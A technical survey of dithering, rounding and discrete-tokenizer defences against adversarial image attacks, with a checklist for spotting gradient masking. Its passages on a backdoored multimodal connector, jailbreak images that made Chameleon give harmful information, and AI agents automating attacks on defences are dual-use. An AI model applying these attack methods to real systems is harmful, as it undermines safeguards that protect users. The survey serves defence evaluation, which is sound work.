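Rounding to a few levels turns smooth areas into flat blotches. With the three levels 0, 0.5 and 1, for example, every value between 0.25 and 0.75 becomes 0.5. Dithering preserves the average brightness of small areas by passing each pixel's rounding error to neighbours that have not yet been rounded. Robert Floyd and Louis Steinberg published the best-known method in 1976. It works through the picture row by row from the top, starting each row at the left, and gives 7/16 of each error to the pixel on the right. The three nearest pixels in the row below get 3/16, 5/16 and 1/16, from left to right.

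The table follows five pixels at the start of the top row, all with the value 0.3:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| With the error from the left | 0.300 | 0.213 | 0.393 | 0.253 | 0.192 |
| Dithered value | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Error passed to the right | −0.088 | +0.093 | −0.047 | −0.108 | +0.084 |

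The first pixel rounds up from 0.3 to 0.5. Dithering subtracts 7/16 of that 0.2 increase from its neighbour, which then rounds down to 0. The five dithered values average 0.3, like the originals, while plain rounding would make all five 0.5.

Dithering can also let an attacker change outputs that would stay fixed if the layer rounded each pixel separately. With separate rounding, an attacker with a budget of 3/255, or about 0.012, cannot push any of these pixels across the threshold at 0.25. With dithering, lowering only the third pixel by 0.012 leaves its own output at 0.5, but the fourth pixel drops to 0.248 and rounds to 0. The fifth then rounds to 0.5.

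The dots have moved, but their average is still 0.3. If the attacker instead lowers every pixel in a large area by 0.012, the area's average output also falls by about 0.012, because the change accumulates in the errors passed between pixels until some dots disappear. Plain rounding would erase this change wherever it doesn't push pixels across a rounding threshold. Dithering therefore scrambles fine-grained perturbations but preserves coarse ones.

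### Halftoning defences of 2020 and 2021

The first dithering defences needed specially trained networks. Ge's *Using Randomness to Defend Against Adversarial Examples in Computer Vision* describes MoNet, a 2020 method that uses Floyd–Steinberg dithering to reduce the number of colours and then encrypts the pixels with a secret key. Ge reports that perturbations computed on other networks transferred to MoNet much less well. That protection depends partly on the attacker not having the key, and an ordinary pretrained model would not work on the encrypted pixels.

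Lo and Patel (2021), in *Error Diffusion Halftoning Against Adversarial Examples*, used dithering to two levels without a key. They tested it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using BPDA with the identity stand-in for the rounding layers:

| Layer | Clean, ordinary training | Under attack | Clean, adversarial training | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.03% | 0.01% | 83.31% | 51.15% |
| Blur | 90.17% | 0.20% | 75.96% | 44.59% |
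| Two-level rounding | 78.87% | 15.26% | 71.66% | 47.34% |
| Two-level dithering | 88.57% | 9.53% | 84.37% | 60.01% |

Dithering alone protected the network less than plain rounding did, although it left the images much easier to classify. Dithering combined with adversarial training scored almost nine points higher than adversarial training alone. But the attack took only five steps, and Lo and Patel expected error diffusion to make BPDA's gradients inaccurate, so part of the gain may come from gradient masking.

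Training through a stand-in gradient also seems to have gone wrong at least once in the same experiment. An adversarially trained network behind JPEG compression classified 24.97% of clean pictures correctly and 38.99% of attacked ones, probably because it had learned to recognise traces of the attack.

### Dithering in front of DINOv2 and PaliGemma

*Dithering Defense* (Belousov and colleagues, May 2026) extended the idea to colour pictures with 2 to 20 levels per channel and applied it to frozen models. Most of the tests used the smallest version of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model trained on unlabelled pictures. The attacker had 50 steps and a budget of 3/255.

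Their strongest attack, the structure invariant attack (SIA), makes several copies of the picture, randomly resizes, flips, rotates or adds noise to blocks of each copy, and averages the gradients. This favours perturbations that survive later changes to the picture. In the main tests the attacker knew the model's weights but not the layer in front. The table gives accuracy on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs:

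| Layer | Clean | PGD | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.89% | 0.00% | 0.39% |
| Rounding, 3 levels | 85.85% | 80.08% | 65.66% |
| Dithering, 3 levels | 91.74% | 87.81% | 75.23% |
| Dithering, 6 levels | 93.84% | 71.30% | 18.35% |
| Dithering, 20 levels | 94.89% | 7.86% | 0.66% |
| Blur alone | 90.83% | 88.60% | 69.72% |
| Dithering, 3 levels, then blur | 90.83% | 88.99% | 79.55% |
| Dithering, 20 levels, then blur | 90.83% | 88.34% | 70.38% |
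| Denoising with a diffusion model | 80.60% | 79.42% | 79.42% |

With three levels, dithering gave higher accuracy than plain rounding, by 6 points on clean pictures and almost 10 under SIA. Blur alone came within a point of three-level dithering on clean pictures and did slightly better under PGD, so the blur provides much of the combined defence's protection. Adding three-level dithering before the blur raised accuracy under SIA by another 10 points without lowering clean accuracy. With 20 levels the benefit almost disappeared, because the blur averages the fine dots back into something close to the original picture.

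The blur also makes very coarse dithering usable. With two levels, DINOv2 classified 27.52% of clean pictures correctly, and blurring the dots raised this to 89.25%.

Larger models performed better on dithered images. On an image-search task under SIA, Belousov and colleagues measured a score of 72.03 out of 100 for the smallest model with three-level dithering, and 88.85 for a model about 14 times as large. The larger model scored 88.91 on clean images without any layer.

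Dithering had a smaller advantage over blur with PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about pictures. On open-ended questions, its accuracy under SIA was 32.70% without a defence, 61.48% with blur and 62.15% with three-level dithering. The attack disturbed the output of PaliGemma's image encoder rather than targeting particular answers.

### Testing the adaptive attack

Belousov and colleagues also tried an attacker who knows about the dithering. The attacker rounds the picture to a chosen number of levels, either at every step or at each step with probability one half, and uses a straight-through gradient. They ran every combination with 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 levels and reported the lowest accuracy. With SIA, accuracy fell from 75.23% to 69.33% for three-level dithering, from 79.55% to 77.33% for dithering with blur, and from 69.72% to 67.37% for blur alone.

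The paper's description of this attack mentions no blur, and the attack probably left it out, since it lowered the accuracy of DINOv2 with blur alone by barely two extra points. An attacker can include blur without approximating its derivatives, because blur is a fixed weighted average of neighbouring pixels and its derivatives are exact. When Lo and Patel gave their attacker full knowledge of the defence, the blurred network's accuracy fell to 0.20%, though with a larger perturbation budget and a weaker blur.

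It is less clear whether the attack used real error diffusion, because the paper mentions differentiating through the dithering but describes the step itself only as quantising the picture, which could mean plain rounding. With three quantisation levels, the difference between the two is large. If pixel values are evenly spread, a budget of 3/255 lets only about 5% of them cross a threshold under plain rounding. The network would then receive almost the same picture at every step, and the attacker would learn little more from 50 steps than from one. With error diffusion, small changes can rearrange dots all over the picture.

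The table shows how three-level dithering with blur performed against each version of the attack. For comparison, its accuracy was 90.83% on clean pictures and 79.55% under the attack that ignored the defence.

| Levels used in the attack | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding half the time | 81.00% | 79.29% | 78.90% | 77.33% | 77.98% |
| Rounding every time | 89.91% | 86.37% | 83.22% | 79.95% | 79.03% |

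The attack did the least damage when it imitated the defence most closely, although closer imitation should make an attack stronger. Rounding to the defence's own three levels at every step lowered accuracy by less than one point. The attack worked best when it rounded to twelve levels in half of its steps and did not round in the rest.

The ordinary attack left the undefended model with an accuracy of 0.39%, but when the attacker always rounded, its accuracy was 91.61%. This could be because the perturbations were designed for rounded pictures and the model received unrounded ones, but the same kind of attack also failed against the three-level defence it was supposed to match. Always rounding had therefore nearly disabled the attack, so the high accuracies are not evidence of robustness. Belousov and colleagues acknowledge that the attack was weakened and attribute this to constant rounding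 over-constraining the gradients.

Some of the attacks meant to represent the worst case are also weaker than the attack that ignores the defence. For dithering to 15 levels without blur, accuracy was 0.79% under ordinary SIA and 1.97% under the best informed version. An attacker who knows about the defence can still use the ordinary attack, so worst-case accuracy should be no higher than 0.79%.

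The 77.33% is thus an upper estimate, and probably a loose one. A stronger attack would use the real dithering and blur in the forward pass, then treat the dithering as the identity and differentiate the blur exactly in the backward pass. This approximation should work well because the dithered image, once blurred, looks much like a blurred copy of the original. Dithering might keep some of its advantage over blur alone under such an attack, but the published tests do not measure how much.

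### Rounding in multimodal models

*Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) includes the defences in its attack but studies a different threat. The attacker publishes a tampered connector, the small module that translates an image encoder's output for a language model. The connector behaves normally until a picture's features land near a particular point, and then the model replies with a fixed phrase. The attacker perturbs ordinary pictures so that their features land near that point.

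The table shows the attack's success rate against PandaGPT, a model that accepts images, sound and text, with three kinds of preprocessing at a perturbation budget of 32/255. Higher figures are worse for the defender.

| Layer | Attack ignores the layer | Attack includes the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 6 bits (64 levels) | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| Rounding to 5 bits (32 levels) | 82.0% | 98.8% |
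| Rounding to 4 bits (16 levels) | 0.0% | 99.0% |
| Slight blur (σ = 0.5) | 29.5% | 98.0% |
| Stronger blur (σ = 1.5) | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.0% | 93.0% |

Rounding to 4 bits appeared to be a perfect defence, but it made no difference once the attacker used a straight-through gradient. Blur failed in the same way. The blur result is more troubling for the dithering defence than the rounding result, because most of that defence's stability under the informed attack came with the blur.

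The experiment leaves open whether three-level dithering would fail at 3/255. Wang and colleagues used a budget more than ten times as large, which is enough to change the rounded value of every pixel at 16 levels. They also attacked a model that had already been tampered with, and their strongest blur was half as wide as the one in front of DINOv2. Their result is still relevant because a zero success rate for an attacker unaware of the defence did not predict the success rate for one who knew about it.

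Rounding may not stop even attackers who don't adapt to it. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) describes perturbations that transfer to eight vision-language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Bit-depth reduction lowered the attack's average success rate only from 43.25% to 41.95%. The paper's figures for the individual models give slightly different averages, 42.0% and 40.3%, but the reduction is still small. On GPT-4o and Gemini, the success rate rose by less than a percentage point. A learned purifier, a neural network that tries to remove perturbations, lowered the average to 30.80%.

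### Discrete image tokens

Some multimodal models already contain a rounding step, but it comes after an encoder network. A discrete image tokenizer uses the encoder to turn a picture into a set of vectors, then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. The indices of these entries are the picture's tokens, which a language model can process much like words.

The codebook blocks gradients just as pixel rounding does, and attackers get around it in the same way, by approximating the blocked step when they compute gradients. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) used a continuous approximation of the tokenizer to attack Chameleon, a family of models that turns pictures into tokens. The resulting images made the models give harmful information for 72.5% of the prompts.

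Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) nevertheless proposed codebooks as a defence in *Q-MLLM*. They quantise both the features of small image patches and a summary of the whole image, and report that the model resisted 98.4% of attempts to make it break its safety rules. They attribute this to quantisation blocking the gradient path an attacker needs. This should make ordinary gradient attacks fail, but Rando and colleagues had already shown how to restore the path in another model. The 98.4% would be strong evidence of robustness only if the test attacks had used such a restored gradient.

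A codebook did not help in a medical imaging test. In *Cracks in Embeddings*, Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026) attached a 128-entry codebook to four frozen chest X-ray encoders and trained it only on clean images. They then tested it on random noise, changes in brightness and contrast, and two query attacks. Performance fell for every encoder, with an average drop of 0.15 for the worst, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Fine-tuning an ordinary predictor on both clean and perturbed images worked better, but its training included the same kinds of perturbation as the test.

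Mansur and colleagues conclude that a discrete bottleneck does not give robustness by itself, but their design does not isolate the bottleneck. It adds the quantised features back to the unquantised ones before classification, so a perturbation can bypass the codebook.

The most direct evidence comes from Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*. One of their attacks never uses the codebook. It looks for the perturbation δ that moves the encoder's vectors h₁ to h_T as far as possible from their original positions:

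max over δ of Σ ‖hᵢ(x + δ) − hᵢ(x)‖², with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

If the vectors move far enough, their nearest codebook entries change. Small pixel changes are enough because the encoder amplifies them before rounding. Even attacks that failed to change the final answer of FuseLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, replaced about 125 of a picture's 128 tokens.

They also attacked complete systems, using a straight-through gradient for the codebook. The table gives average accuracy over several datasets, with the original tokenizer and with one they had fine-tuned adversarially at 8/255:

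| System | Tokenizer | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuseLIP, classification and retrieval | Original | 77.3% | 4.0% | 0.6% |
| | Fine-tuned | 72.2% | 55.2% | 38.3% |
| UniTok, classification | Original | 84.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Fine-tuned | 77.8% | 65.1% | 50.1% |
| UniTok with a language model, questions | Original | 66.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| | Fine-tuned | 59.1% | 47.1% | 39.4% |

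The fine-tuning changes only the tokenizer's encoder, training it to produce, for an attacked image, the vectors that the original encoder produced for the clean one. The codebook and the language model stay frozen and still receive the kind of input they were trained on. The method uses no labels and needs only one pass through ImageNet. In a comparison on a smaller tokenizer, each training step took less than half as long as a step of adversarial training on the whole system.

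The main argument for putting a rounding layer in front of a frozen model is that adversarial training of the image encoder would require retraining the entire model, as Belousov and colleagues hold for PaliGemma. Work by Bhagwatkar and colleagues weakens this argument. They avoided full retraining for tokenizers by keeping the encoder's outputs close to the originals, using a method adapted from earlier work on CLIP, an image encoder without a codebook.

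## Testing whether a quantising defence works

A quantised classifier can score well under attack because its quantising layer rounded the perturbation away, or because the attack failed to find a perturbation that survives rounding. Comparing the rounded image before and after the attack helps show which happened. For example, if pixel values are evenly spread, an attack that moves every value by 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with eight output levels should change about 675 of an image's 3,072 rounded values.

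If PGD changes only a handful of rounded values in a picture where hundreds are within reach of a threshold, the attack has failed. If hardly any values are within reach, as in many MNIST digits, the quantising layer itself gives the protection. The result is harder to interpret when an attack changes hundreds of rounded values without changing the classifier's answer. The network may tolerate those changes, or the attack may have chosen the wrong ones, and only stronger attacks can determine which.

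### Five signs of masked gradients

Athalye and colleagues list five behaviours that suggest masked gradients, and warn that the list may be incomplete. A staircase layer can also hide some of these signs or imitate them.

1. A one-step attack does more damage than an iterative one, which has probably got stuck. Clean-trained thermometer networks showed this sign. A hard staircase does not, because it stalls FGSM and PGD alike. The warning in that case is a tie, with accuracy under both attacks exactly equal to clean accuracy.
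2. A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one. This is the sign a quantiser is most likely to show. Perturbations transferred from another network move every pixel and so cross many thresholds, while PGD on a steep staircase moves only the few pixels that have a gradient. Transferred images gave the first warning about thermometer encoding.
3. An attack with an unlimited budget still leaves some images correctly classified. Plain PGD on a hard staircase leaves accuracy at its clean value even at ε = 0.5, where the strongest attack would reduce any classifier to chance.
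4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. With a quantiser, this sign means a lot when it appears and little when it doesn't. Random crossings mostly cancel in a large picture, so random search can fail on a network that is easy to fool.
5. A larger budget does not make the attack more successful. A quantiser can produce such a plateau honestly, because if every pixel starts on a level, no budget below half a step changes anything. Half a step is about 18/255 with eight levels. If accuracy stays flat well beyond that point, the attack is almost certainly at fault.

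### What AutoAttack contains

AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's standard test, automates part of this checking. It runs four attacks:

- Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the usual training loss
- Auto-PGD aimed at particular wrong classes, with a loss that stays the same if all the logits are multiplied by a constant
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that carries an image into a chosen wrong class
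- Square Attack, which changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help, using only the model's outputs

The first three attacks in AutoAttack need gradients. A hard quantiser stalls all three, so the result depends entirely on the fourth, Square Attack, which decides which changes to keep by comparing the model's outputs from one query to the next. If the model is random, chance variation in those outputs can make a change look like an improvement when it isn't.

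When AutoAttack detects a randomised model, it prints a warning that recommends a different version of the attack. That version drops Square Attack and runs only Auto-PGD, which averages 20 gradients at each step to smooth out the randomness. This is a poor test for a defence that adds noise and then rounds, because all 20 gradients are zero and so is their average.

For this reason, RobustBench, the main leaderboard based on AutoAttack, restricts which models it accepts. Its maintainers argue that a standard test can accurately estimate the robustness of most models that meet the restrictions, and they welcome adaptive attacks as a complement.

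### A smooth layer that masks its gradients

A layer can mask gradients even if it has no steps. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, put a small denoising network in front of an image classifier. The denoiser is fully differentiable, and a shortcut connection adds its input to its output, which normally helps gradients to flow. They froze the classifier and trained the denoiser on adversarial examples for at most one pass through the data, with a very small learning rate, so the denoiser hardly changed the images.

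They also built ensembles of three such models and picked one at random for each query. For the adaptive attack, they ignored the denoiser and took gradients from the classifier alone. For the ensembles, they used the version of AutoAttack for randomised models and added Square Attack. The table shows accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation size of 8/255.

| Classifiers behind the denoiser | Clean | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | With Square Attack added | Adaptive attack |
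|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18, ordinary training | 91% | 75% | 1% or less | 0% |
| Three ResNet-18s, ordinary training | 91% | – | 70% | 3% |
| Three vision transformers, ordinary training | 96% | – | 74% | 1% |
| One network, adversarially trained at 2/255 | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| Three networks, adversarially trained at 2/255 | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |

The 90.8% would have been far above any result on the leaderboard. The true figure is at most 18.2%, and any robustness probably comes from the classifiers' adversarial training. With ordinary classifiers, the ensembles scored 70% to 74% but had almost no robustness.

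Square Attack exposed the weakness of the single ordinary model but not of the ensembles, so defeating the whole attack suite required both masked gradients and randomness. Randomness alone did not protect the ensemble of three ordinary ResNet-18s. Without the denoiser, plain PGD reduced its accuracy to 2%, because the three networks shared an architecture and the same perturbations fooled all of them.

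The models showed several of the five signs. Square Attack lowered the accuracy of the single models far more than the gradient attacks did, and accuracy stayed above zero even at ε = 1, where the attacker may submit any image. Boytsov and colleagues checked for numerical faults and found none, so the cause differs from that in a very sharp soft staircase, where slopes round to zero. Making a quantiser differentiable therefore doesn't guarantee that PGD can attack it.

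### Adaptive tests that were too weak

A defence that withstands the adaptive attack in its own paper may still not be robust. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, although almost all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks. Those papers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without working out how to change it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues used no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, staying as close as possible to plain gradient descent on the whole defence.

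K-winners-take-all, the defence most like a staircase, keeps the k largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can alter which activations are kept, so the output can change abruptly. Tramèr's group ran PGD for 100 steps, estimating a smoothed gradient at each step from 20,000 small perturbations of the picture. The attack used about two million queries per picture and lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with this defence from 50.0% to 0.16%. The same method should work on a quantiser if the perturbations are large enough to cross thresholds.

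### A test sequence for a quantiser

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) attacked a classifier that looks at noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. The classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 61.8% under AutoAttack and 10.9% under their adaptive attacks.

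1. Attack the base model and transfer the result. The tester removes the quantiser, computes perturbations for the network behind it, and submits them to the full classifier. This needs no stand-in gradient, and a white-box attack that does worse is broken. Zhang and colleagues got 54.0% by running PGD on the full defence. When they replaced its method of combining predictions with a plain average and transferred the perturbations, they got 32.6%. If the base network has only ever seen rounded pictures, its gradients on unrounded ones may be poor, so a copy trained on ordinary pictures is worth attacking too.

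2. Run BPDA with several stand-ins and sharpness values, keeping the real quantiser in the forward pass. Many stand-ins steer PGD in exactly the same way, so the tester also needs variants that can change the direction of the attack, such as a soft staircase in both passes or a gradient averaged over random noise. It is hard to guess the best one beforehand. In the dithering study, the attack that imitated the defence most closely did the least damage.

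3. Vary the step size and the number of steps. At 8/255, a value needs 16 steps of 1/255 to travel from one end of its permitted range to the other, so a short run of small steps may never reach a threshold. Large steps push many pixels across at once. Each crossing changes the gradient for the other pixels, and the attack can end up jumping back and forth. The number of steps is high enough when adding more no longer lowers accuracy.

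4. Add an attack that uses only queries, with changes large enough to cross a threshold. It gives a check that doesn't depend on the choice of stand-in. On an ordinary adversarially trained network, such attacks should lose to PGD. Boytsov and colleagues measured 62% accuracy for a ResNet-50 under a version of PGD that estimates gradients from queries, and 53% under standard PGD. If the query attack wins, the gradient attack needs repair. With a random layer, the tester should average several outputs before deciding whether a change helped.

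5. Raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero. An attack that fails when it may change the picture completely says nothing about smaller budgets. One of the thirteen defences had reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, which should have been a warning. A better attack reduced it to 5% at 0.031.

6. Count the worst result for each image, as AutoAttack does, because a real attacker can try every attack. The strongest versions of the two attacks by Zhang's group left 11.3% and 13.8% accuracy separately, and 10.9% together. The gain was small there because the two attacks broke mostly the same images, but attacks that fail for different reasons can add much more. With a random layer, the tester has to repeat each final measurement, or images misclassified by chance will count as successful attacks.

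7. Compare the result with the same base model without the layer, after the same training and under equally thorough attacks. Otherwise, robustness that comes from the training looks like an effect of the quantiser. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. As with thermometer encoding, the attack used in training had been too weak.

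The attack needs testing as well. Zhang and colleagues used a check from earlier work. The tester replaces the network's last layer and trains the new one so that every picture has an adversarial version close by. An attack that fails to find some of these versions is too weak. The attack in the original evaluation of the defence found them for only 60% of the pictures. If the defence is a quantiser, the adversarial version must still differ from the original after rounding, or no attack could find it.

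An attack can also exceed its perturbation budget by accident. In the first version of the report by Zhang's group, a bug allowed perturbations ten times too large, because the attack ran in stages and each stage measured the budget from the output of the one before. After the inventor of the defence found the mistake, the group saved the finished images and checked them with a separate program. When the defence is a quantiser, that program must measure the image before the quantiser rounds it, because rounding alone can change a pixel by more than the budget. Saving the images with whole-number pixel values also ensures that the attack is tested on images someone could submit.

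### The figures to beat

The best adversarially trained models are the standard for judging any new defence. Bunzel found in July 2026 that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024. The leading CIFAR-10 model has 75.28% robust accuracy, as noted earlier. The leading ImageNet model has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy at 4/255.

Both records include a step that resembles quantisation. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, took networks that others had trained adversarially, froze them, and added an operation before each activation function. If a is a value inside the network, μ is the average for its channel over the training data and σ is the standard deviation, the operation gives

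μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and a otherwise

Here α is a constant that sets the width of the flat part, chosen to give the most robustness without lowering clean accuracy. Values near the average all become equal to it, which removes small perturbations. At the edges of the flat part the output jumps by ασ, just as a quantiser's output jumps at a threshold.

Without this step, the same networks score 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 59.56% on ImageNet under AutoAttack. Amini and colleagues add the step after training because the gradient is zero on the flat part. The step's gains of 1.6 and 2.6 points could therefore be partly due to gradient masking. AutoAttack alone cannot rule that out, so the figures without the step are the safer baseline.

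The leading CIFAR-10 models are large networks, some trained with extra data, so a small quantised network will perform worse than them however well its quantising layer works. Comparing a defence with these models shows whether it is competitive, but only a comparison with its own base model shows whether the quantiser contributes anything.

### AI agents as attackers

AI agents have begun to automate adaptive attacks, although Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that such attacks could not be automated because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences they studied. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language models the code of 51 published defences and 24 simplified ones written as exercises. They counted a defence as broken if an agent reduced its accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on clean inputs.

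The agents worked in four stages: getting the defence running, making it differentiable, finding a useful one-step attack, and extending that attack to PGD. In the March 2025 version, the best agent on published defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It got 31 of the 51 defences running, made 22 differentiable, found a one-step attack for 13, and broke 11.

Quantisers are awkward for such an agent because they need a stand-in gradient. When the agent had a defence running but could not make it differentiable, the cause was nearly always a component with no simple differentiable version. In one case it wrote a false gradient that only added up the pixels, which gave the attack no useful direction. When PGD followed misleading gradients, the agent never worked out how to repair them. Hard-rounding each pixel separately should be among the easier cases, since the identity function is an obvious stand-in.

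The final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from later in 2025, reports higher success rates. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13%. All the agents together broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the exercises, so much of the difficulty lay in handling messy research code. In the March version, no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library.

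These rates probably understate what agents can do now. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents designed white-box attacks on language models that beat more than 30 existing methods, though its tests did not involve image classifiers. Running an agent against a new defence is cheap, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence in the March 2025 tests. Anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the saved images through the classifier, but a failed attack doesn't establish that the defence is robust, because the agent may have got stuck on the rounding step.
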